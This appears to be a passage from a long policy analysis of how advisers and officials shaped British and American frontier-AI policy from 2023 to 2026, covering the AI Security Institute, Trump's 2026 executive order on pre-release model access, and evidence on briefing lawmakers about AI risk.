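"I personally am not an AI doomer," he added. He thought the United States could get the benefits of AI if it managed its risks, and that Trump should try to agree a global framework with Xi Jinping.

Sullivan had spent four years on rivalry with China, and it still shaped how he described AI. But he also mentioned systems with capabilities nobody had prepared for, which was not part of his case for the chip controls in 2022. He may have changed his mind, or felt freer to speak, but it is impossible to tell which from the interview. He gave no probabilities and did not explain how the worst outcomes would come about. A successor who heard only this warning would have known that Sullivan was worried, but not what evidence would make him less worried.

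Axios also reported that Biden's senior staff were blunter in background conversations, where they had "basically said" that nothing mattered except keeping China from winning. The journalists were paraphrasing people they did not name, and taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with the administration's hundreds of pages of work on civil rights and consumer protection.

### Why both governments moved in 2023

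Public alarm after ChatGPT explains the timing better than anything else. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced his summit, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). But the relaxed British white paper appeared four months after ChatGPT, and much of what happened between it and the summit announcement was alarm among experts. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed the declaration.

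Others suspect the companies of acting in their own interest. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against corporate control of AI, argues that talk of existential risk drew attention away from harms the companies were already causing. It points out that Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported a related suspicion that technology money was funding safety advocates in Washington whose proposals would protect the leading companies from competition. It quoted Robin Hanson, an economist, who thought many of these advocates sincerely believed that a few closely watched companies would be safer than many. Sincere advice and self-interested lobbying can lead to the same policy, so it is impossible to tell from the policy alone which one produced it.

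Lobbying better explains why the measures were weak than why they were introduced. The companies did not hand over their model weights, and Britain passed no law. The companies would hardly have needed to frighten Sunak to get that result, because the government had already promised light-touch regulation in its March white paper.

Rivalry between states clearly affected American chip policy, which came before ChatGPT. It explains the Bletchley summit less well, since Sunak invited China over objections from his own party. He did want Britain to lead, and the Institute for Government thought he would be happy with the publicity (*Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*). He had studied business at Stanford, liked technology and was far behind in the polls. In 2025, after leaving office, he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. There is no evidence that he took any decision in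 office with those jobs in mind.

The advisers' influence is easiest to see in the form each policy took. Both governments faced the same alarm and the same companies in the same months. Britain, advised largely by investors and entrepreneurs, hired technical staff and built a body to test models. The White House had a domestic policy veteran, a national security adviser and a specialist in computing power, and its order drew on all three. But Biden could also compel the companies to report because they were American, a power Sunak lacked, so he could only ask. The contrast therefore suggests that advisers mattered but doesn't show how much.

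### What lasted

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting rule, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶ operations, apparently the first public model to do so by a clear margin. In September 2025 California passed a law that uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. Trump has not restored Biden's order, but in 2026 he signed his own, which gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

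The British institute survived two changes of prime minister. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour had promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated this as a retreat from AI safety. The institute did stop working on bias and free speech, but Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that began at Bletchley.

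Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In spring 2026 the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the safety of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to CEPA, and it published an evaluation within a week. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. MPs questioned the Prime Minister about a report that Anthropic had held back its latest model (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The institute's access resumed after 17 days.

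Even with access to a model, the institute can find dangers but cannot certify that the model is safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of testing was not strong enough to rule out all risks. The institute also answers to ministers much more readily than to Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request for a meeting had not been confirmed after almost two months.

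The institute may have outlasted Biden's order because of who took office next. Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, whereas Labour broadly agreed with Sunak about AI. Building an organisation may still work better than signing an order, since a new leader may find its staff, equipment and contacts useful, while a president can cancel an order with a signature. But the institute has not yet faced a hostile prime minister, who could close it quickly because no law requires it to exist.

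Several of the people lasted too.

| Person | Around 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's adviser on AI | Joint head of the AI Security Institute |
| Ollie Ilott | Downing Street official, then the institute's director | Head of the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce |
| Jade Leung | Left OpenAI to join Hogarth's taskforce | Vice-chair of the institute and part-time adviser |
| Patrick Vallance | Chief scientific adviser until that spring | Chair of the AI Taskforce |

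Clifford advised Keir Starmer on AI for part of 2025. In 2026 a House of Commons committee expressed concern in a letter that he had taken "a global lobbying role" while chairing ARIA. The network that brought AI risk to the government's attention in 2023 was small and has remained so. This preserves expertise but may also lead the Prime Minister's advisers to make the same mistakes.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and soon moved the institute into his own department. He also set up an AI Taskforce, whose main job is to use AI for growth and better public services. Its chair, Vallance, reports directly to him, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ilott runs the taskforce from day to day, as Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

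Burnham may have no full-time personal adviser on AI. Leung stepped back from that post for personal reasons at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a successor "in due course". Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser in late October, and the government does not seem to have named one by the end of November.

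The warning that most visibly moved Burnham came through an official body, the AI Security Institute, although de Zoete, a familiar figure, helped to write it. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), he and his fellow director wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that they thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer. They also told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham had telephoned Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November to ask what they were seeing in their own research.

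On 30 November Burnham read the directors' conclusion to a committee of MPs, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham kept the caveat, whereas Stevens's colleagues in Whitehall usually dropped such caveats. But the statement his office issued under his name that day, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), left it out and declared that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The same announcement created a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. He had also asked the institute to publish its letter, so other ministers could read the directors' own wording.

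## How a few people moved US policy on frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 by revoking Biden's order on AI, and for more than a year his government opposed most new rules for the companies building frontier models. In June 2026 he signed an order that lets those companies voluntarily submit their most capable models for government examination before release. Reporters, relying mostly on anonymous officials, have identified about ten people who were directly involved in the change.

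### David Sacks and the first year

Trump's first AI adviser in his second term was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes his approach as moving fast, removing regulation and treating China as a greater threat than any catastrophe AI might cause.

Dean Ball worked in the White House science office for several months in 2025 and drafted most of the administration's AI Action Plan. In an interview with Statecraft, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he described how people gained influence there. His office controlled no budget, and job titles mattered much less than he had expected. Colleagues invited people who they thought would say something useful at short notice. This gave specialists an opening, because many officials had no settled way of thinking about AI. When agencies sent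 conflicting comments on the plan, whoever was drafting it, usually Ball, chose between them.

In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and also ran the National Security Council, reorganised the council, and its work on AI passed to Ball by default. The council, the formal body where Jost and colleagues had found the clearest signs of advisers' influence, lost much of its role in AI policy.

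Ball also recalled that interviewers for White House jobs wanted to know whether applicants could work out where Trump would stand on a question he had never discussed. Advisers who are good at this may do what the president wants without asking him, which makes it hard to separate their influence from his.

Sacks's critics said he stood to gain from the policies he recommended. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the charge, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the government's ethics rules and that the job had cost him money.

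An AI investor gains from light regulation whether or not it is good for the country. Calvert's argument therefore implies that an official can learn very little about a rule from Sacks's opposition to it, but that his support would be informative.

### Mythos and the Treasury

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks left the post in late March 2026 but went on advising Trump from outside. In April, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at hacking that general release might help criminals attack critical infrastructure. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, worried about what such a model could do to the financial system.

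Bessent found a receptive listener in Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, a political strategist who had not usually dealt with AI. On 17 April she and Bessent met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. The meeting was awkward to arrange because the government was fighting Anthropic in court. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". Trump had told every agency to stop using its products, although the court case had put that instruction on hold. Wiles, as a gatekeeper, still let in Amodei, whom the president had publicly shunned. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone up to her so that she could "hear Dario out" and decide how much of the drama was real.

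Both sides called the meeting productive. One American official said more cynically that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic did need allies in the government, and a frightening model got its chief executive into the White House. But officials also had evidence from other sources that such models existed. Kahn reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute.

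The timing of the threat probably helped as well. Ball thought a White House chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead. A warning about what AI may do in the 2030s is unlikely to get her attention, but a model that already exists and might help someone break into a bank is an immediate problem, and dealing with it was partly Bessent's job.

Bessent soon clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advised the president on defending against hackers. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly and that the two disagreed about who was responsible for what. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested in May that the government might license AI models much as it approves medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying the president was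 not "in the business of picking winners and losers". She wanted some oversight, but apparently nothing like licensing.

### The cancelled signing

By the third week of May, officials from several departments had been negotiating an executive order for weeks. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that most of the leaked draft concerned the government's own defences against hackers. The disputed part invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, so that it could find and fix vulnerabilities first. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out using this part to create a licensing system.

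Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the draft. Sacks attended official briefings on it that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon.

That night Sacks began to raise concerns. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that he phoned Trump on Thursday morning, surprising White House staff, who had thought he was on their side. He warned that the order would slow American companies and help China, and that the voluntary review might later become compulsory. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

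Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the AI executive order. He said America was ahead of China and everyone else, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to Trump, but it is unclear whether they did so in time to affect his decision. According to *Silicon override* (2026), three people familiar with the matter said that calls from Sacks and industry leaders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, helped persuade Trump not to sign. Musk denied this, writing that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta also said that Zuckerberg's call came afterwards, according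 to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026).

Axios placed all three men's conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That does not settle the question, because Trump could have decided early on Thursday and taken the later calls before most people had heard about his decision. Semafor added that the industry's campaign worked because it appealed to officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who already agreed with it.

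### The order Trump signed

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after he had refused. Its text was "nearly identical" to the leaked draft (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found two notable differences. The order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also required the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, whereas the draft had named only the head of a standards institute within his department.

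WIRED credited the revival to Wiles, working with Bessent and Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not delay an order indefinitely, because their models would only become more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting, which Sacks joined by phone, and Trump approved the order that night.

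The Federal Register text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Because these partners get access before the public does, the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

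The review covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify, using a classified set of tests. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological virus or deceived its own developers. The order addressed the warning about hackers that Bessent had brought to the White House. Biden's order had used the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough proxy for danger of any kind, and had made reporting compulsory.

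### Whether a review would help China

Sacks and his allies believed that the United States and China were racing to develop the most advanced AI and that delays would help China. Whether a review helps China depends on what it delays. Suppose the best American model on sale is six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If every American company waits 90 days before releasing a model and Chinese companies do not wait, the lead shrinks to about three months. If the wait is 30 days, it shrinks to about five.

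Reviewing the next model does not shrink the lead further, because the company can keep working during the review and all its releases are delayed by the same amount. The lead keeps shrinking only if waiting also slows research, for instance by delaying the revenue that pays for it. Opponents of the order could reasonably fear this, since frontier models are very expensive to build. But a review does not reduce the lead in the models that American companies and the government can use privately.

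A more practical objection was that the government might have too many models to review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months. At that rate, if all six qualified, the government would be reviewing six models at any time with 90-day reviews, and two with 30-day reviews. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the government's small testing centre had the resources to review six at once. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that the order did not explain how the agencies would get the staff they needed.

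Opponents also feared that officials would use their say over trusted partners to favour some companies, and that the voluntary system would become compulsory. The clause against licensing could not rule this out, because a later president can replace the executive order.

Supporters of an order replied that without one the government would still interfere, but with no settled rules. The White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but it did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's similar model. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and warned that after a serious attack a president would probably hastily impose harsher measures.

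Trump's supporters disagreed about this. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies urged him to make testing compulsory. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns about AI's risks, so its figure may be somewhat too high, but Kahn notes that many other polls have found Americans worried about AI.

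### Who changed the president's mind

Trump cancelled the signing of an order on 21 May, then signed almost the same document on 2 June. Comparing the two decisions holds his general dispositions constant, as Jost and colleagues did when they compared meetings under the same president. The leader model, in which decisions follow those dispositions, explains the cancellation well. It does not explain so easily how an order he disliked got within three hours of a signing ceremony, or why he later signed it. The adviser model, in which advisers shape decisions through their counsel, explains both better.

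A defender of the leader model could reasonably argue that Trump knew what he wanted all along and waited until he got it. He said that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, and the aspect that most obviously threatened the US lead over China was the 90-day wait. His aides cut it to 30 days, most of the way to the 14 that some in the industry had wanted. But Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who works at BGR, thought the change was only a minor win for the industry. In his view, Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war".

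A third possibility is that the companies mattered more than either the president or his staff. WIRED's sources said Trump approved the order because he felt there was enough industry support for a 30-day window. If so, the aides' main achievement was finding terms the companies would accept.

The evidence for these claims varies a good deal in quality.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
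| Trump stopped the order to protect the lead over China | Trump, in public |
| Sacks telephoned that morning and surprised the staff | Unnamed officials |
| Musk and Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump beforehand | Unnamed people; Musk and Meta deny it |
| Trump "just hates regulation" | One unnamed source |
| Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order | Unnamed sources who spoke to WIRED |
| The period of access fell from 90 days to 30 | The leaked draft and the signed order |

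The unnamed sources had reasons to favour one reading or the other. The person who said that Trump "just hates regulation" also called the order "just something doomers wanted", so they probably opposed it and wanted the cancellation to look like the president's own decision. An official who said that Sacks had "derailed" the order seems to have wanted it signed, and may have found it easier to blame Sacks than Trump. The people who told WIRED about Wiles's victory may have worked for her.

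Several of the articles also shared sources, so there were fewer independent accounts than articles. The Jakarta Post and Gulf News carried the same news agency story, which relied on Politico and The Washington Post. Kahn relied partly on the same two outlets, and Frazier and Rozenshtein repeated the remark about hating regulation that had appeared in Axios. As with advisers who read the same briefings, ten articles of this kind may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

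The order's text also suggests that Bessent had influence, and this evidence does not depend on anonymous sources. The order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, although the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the standards institute usually lead such work. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the reason may be Bessent's large personal role. Staff cuts at CISA may be another reason, since the Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third. Even so, the Treasury has no obvious expertise in hacking and probably would not have got the job if its secretary had taken no interest.

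Anonymous accounts make it very likely that Sacks called Trump and that Wiles and Bessent pressed for the order, but they cannot show how much any of them changed Trump's mind. Most plausibly, Trump's dislike of regulation made the order easy to stop, and he signed it twelve days later because his staff kept working on it and the companies accepted the shorter wait. Weeks of work by several departments produced the order, and a private call to the president delayed it. This roughly fits Jost and colleagues' finding that Cold War presidents' advisers had a detectable influence in formal meetings but not in informal ones, though one episode is very little evidence for such a pattern.

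### Export controls and a "hoax"

Later in June, influence over AI policy shifted towards Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped the administration's AI policy with Sacks, was about to leave the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Lutnick had been out of favour for going off message in television interviews. Then Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, and Lutnick put export controls on Anthropic, which led to its Mythos and Fable models being taken down. Days later he stood beside Trump at a press conference during the G7 summit.

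Lutnick's department runs export controls, a legal power that Sacks and the White House science office lacked. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* reported that one source dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers". Bessent had no formal authority over AI testing either, but companies trusted him and took their complaints to him.

Axios described the controls as amounting to a licensing system. Sacks had warned of this on 21 May, so he was right that the government might start to compel companies. But the government used a separate power, against a single company, within weeks of signing an order that ruled out licensing. Supporters of the order could say they had wanted to avoid this kind of improvised intervention.

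By early September the White House had finalised its framework for reviewing models but had not published it. Officials were still debating whether to create a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks opposed the idea and told ministers from the G20 countries that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

The same month, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, drew wide attention in Washington with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. The hosts of *All-In* spent much of their next episode portraying the reaction as an organised campaign by "doomers". Three days later, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage at the podcast's conference. Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", and the audience cheered.

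This does not contradict the order Trump had signed in June, which deals with hackers, theft and the defence of computer networks and does not mention losing control of an AI system. Bessent and Wiles had persuaded him to act on a danger that resembled ones he already knew, and they may never have tried to persuade him of the larger danger of losing control. Sacks had been telling him since early 2025 that catastrophe was not the main threat, though Trump may have believed that anyway.

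Basu reports that Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, answered criticism of Sacks's influence by saying that Trump had always heard a range of views from experts, and that keeping an open line to technology leaders had helped widen America's lead. The events of May and June partly support this, because Trump heard from both camps and ended up with a compromise. But he seems to have heard them separately at first, which gives an advantage to whoever speaks last. On 1 June, Sacks and Bessent took part in the same meeting, so each could answer the other.

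The range of experts was also somewhat narrow. Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and another host of *All-In*. Trump has asked the council for a report on AI's risks. As with Sacks's advice, a warning from its members would be far more informative than reassurance.

### Clayton's task force

At the end of September Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" by the biggest AI developers under a voluntary safety agreement. A few days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Clayton also leads a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them. Counting from the announcement in early October,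 the report is due around the end of January 2027. Clayton said the president wanted America to stay ahead in superintelligence and to put Americans' interests first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

The task force has to reconcile the same camps that fought over the order. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent and Wiles favour some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, fear slowing companies down. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force and previously worked in Silicon Valley, told Curi that fixed rules would quickly go out of date and could have unintended consequences. He preferred outside audits that report to a company's board, because directors who ignored a bad result could face serious trouble under securities law.

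Kupor's argument against fixed rules is reasonable, and the falling cost of computing had already weakened the threshold in Biden's order. But audits work only if the auditors know what to test for, and the government has become less open about its own testing. Its testing centre in the Commerce Department, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing results and has no permanent head. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This could bring test results to the president faster, but it could also let his staff soften findings that outsiders can no longer check.

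In November Trump lost or moved two of the three people WIRED had credited with reviving the order. He replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller from 9 November and moved her to what he called the "Trump Political Operation" (Whisnant 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Cairncross left later that month, and Clayton took over his work as well. A senior official said this would last only until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as Cairncross's successor. A former CISA official suggests in Sabin (2026), *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, that the change could concentrate more authority in the White House.

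How much Wiles's departure matters depends on which account of her role is right. In June Axios reported that she was not usually involved in AI policy from day to day. In December The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* said she had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months, coordinating all the departments that worked on AI. Her role may have grown over the summer, or the two outlets may have talked to different people. The June order requires agencies to consult the chief of staff, through the national cyber director, when they design the review of frontier models. Miller is now chief of staff, and Clayton is national cyber director for the time being.

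## Ways to bring a technical account of AI risk to an official

The warning about hackers that President Trump acted on in June 2026 reached the White House through his Treasury secretary. Researchers who worry about a larger AI catastrophe rarely have a cabinet member to explain the risk for them. They can brief politicians themselves, place someone with technical training in a politician's office, or work through the government's testing bodies. They can also show officials what a model does, contribute to an assessment that many governments use, or look for a messenger the official already trusts.

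| Route | What it delivers | Who usually hears it | How it tends to fail | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct briefing | A short explanation and a request | Legislators and their staff | Polite interest, then nothing | Trials on other subjects; advocates' own accounts |
| Technical fellow | Quick answers and help with drafting | One office or agency | Critics distrust whoever pays the fellow | Press reports |
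| Government evaluators | Test results, some of them secret | Ministers and their staff | Companies or ministers withdraw their cooperation | Recent British and American cases |
| Live demonstration | A vivid example | Whoever is in the room | People remember the example but not how rare it is | Anecdotes |
| Shared assessment | What many experts accept, and where they differ | Staff, and ministers who quote it | It is long and dates quickly | A few ministers' speeches |
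| Trusted messenger | The official's attention | The official in person | The messenger gets the content wrong | Historical cases |

The evidence is best for briefings, because researchers have tested them in randomised trials, though on subjects a long way from AI.

### Trials with mayors, aid officials and Congress

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether telling mayors about research changes what their towns do. At a 2016 convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A local instructor described studies in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes, and showed the mayors a sample letter. The mayors left with a printed summary.

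About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the town halls to ask whether the towns sent reminder letters. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised the chance by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points. Because most of the invited mayors stayed away, the session led about one extra town to send reminder letters for every 26 invitations.

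That is a good result for 45 minutes, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an easy case. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and a third of towns already sent them. The mayors knew and trusted the host, a national association of municipalities. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the mayors might have done the same if someone had recommended the letters without mentioning any research.

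In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated the effect of a programme for young children and could then pay to see the result of a real study. On average they moved 37 per cent of the way from their own estimate towards the study's, which is near the top of the range psychologists find when people take advice. About a quarter did not change their estimate. The officials gave larger studies more weight, but less than they should have. One study was about eleven times as large as another from a similar country, so it should have counted about eleven times as heavily relative to what the officials already believed, but it counted less than twice as heavily.

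Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness among 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and workshops the two banks ran. About a fifth were government officials, mostly mid-ranking, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. The officials expected aid programmes to work better than the researchers did and were surer of it, although they knew less about the programmes. When shown new results, all three groups changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise a result is. Their own ranges ended up 31 per cent too narrow.

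Participants did better when they saw how many people a study had covered than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, so a briefer can easily give the number of people instead. The preference for good news is less certain, since Hjort and colleagues looked for it among the Brazilian officials and did not find it. "Good news" here meant a programme that worked better than expected, so neither study shows whether officials discount bad news about a danger.

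*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in 96 US congressional offices. Staff in one group of offices explained what they needed to know about child and family policy, then met small teams of researchers who worked on it. The second group received only publicly available material. Over six months, 23 per cent more of the offices in the first group than in the second introduced a bill on the subject that mentioned research.

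The count included bills that only called for a study, so the result does not show that research changed what any bill would do. In a survey, staff in the offices that received help valued research 7 per cent more than other staff did as a way of understanding an issue, but they did not place more value on using it directly to make policy.

Of these groups, the mayors most resemble heads of government, because voters elect them directly and they can decide a good deal alone. The congressional staff most resemble the people who draft AI laws. Vivalt and Coville's participants resemble the people who brief ministers. According to the paper, more senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on such briefings. But all three trials dealt with programmes that researchers had already tried and measured, not with a danger that has never happened or a measure that a rich industry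 might oppose.

### Briefing politicians about AI

The fullest account of briefings on AI comes from ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, began meeting British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts among them. She estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80 to 85 per cent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most MPs have three to five staff, many of whom mainly deal with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in these offices had time to study AI.

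She found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" put the burden of proof on her, a stranger. So she began with the 2023 declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and let the politician read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it. This works as an introduction, but the politician learns from it who is worried, not how the harm would happen, so she then had to explain how companies train AI models and why even their developers understand so little of what goes on inside them.

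In conversation, lawmakers also raised objections that a written report would have missed. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. Another interrupted halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she has since brought up practical next steps much earlier.

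By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, parliamentarians started introducing her to one another and found it easier to sign because colleagues they trusted had done so. Australian civil servants told Haynes and colleagues that they found experts in much the same way. Because trust in colleagues made signing easier, the later signatures are weaker evidence of the argument's strength than the early ones.

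By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, including 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The statement mentions extinction and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. At the start, staff and MPs had told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign with eight others and concludes it was among the fastest, with about three people doing the briefings. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, and MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an emergency.

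That assessment comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They disclose this, but they also chose which campaigns to compare. MPs' signatures also do not change the law by themselves. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a campaign for a climate bill in which 412 MPs signed a motion. Signing the motion was an easier thing to ask of MPs, but Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years later. When lgonza's assessment came out, MPs had not yet considered the data centre amendment.

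Briefings in Washington produced a similar mixture of interest and inaction. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus describes 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023, arranged mostly by emailing strangers. Staff were curious and grateful, and many seemed worried about extinction and glad that someone else was working on it. Orpheus counted about four who cared a great deal and were in a position to help advance a bill.

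Orpheus regretted not bringing a draft bill, which many staff asked for, and bringing a policy paper of more than 20 pages when one page would have been better. In Britain, ControlAI seems to have also concluded that a draft bill is useful. According to its *Campaign Statement*, it prepared a full bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to Downing Street.

Orpheus also rarely stressed loss of control, listing it among several other dangers, so the staff's interest is weak evidence that they would have accepted that warning. Legislators who say they take AI risk seriously may mean very different things by it. At a House roundtable in April 2026, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), one member worried about civil servants giving sensitive data to chatbots. Another asked about fake pornography, and a third feared that an AI system might stop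 the armed forces from killing people because it thought this immoral.

In all these accounts, the person giving the briefing also judges how well it went. People who agree to a meeting are probably more interested than those who ignore the email, and advocates whose meetings went badly have less reason to write about them. None of the accounts has a comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the 125 would have signed a year later without a briefing. García Martínez thinks the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress also helped to change minds in Parliament.

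### When someone says that an official agrees

Advocates often report that a minister or senior aide privately agrees with them. Even honest reports of this kind deserve some doubt, mainly because politicians are polite. García Martínez and Orpheus both noticed that nobody ever told them a meeting had been a waste of time.

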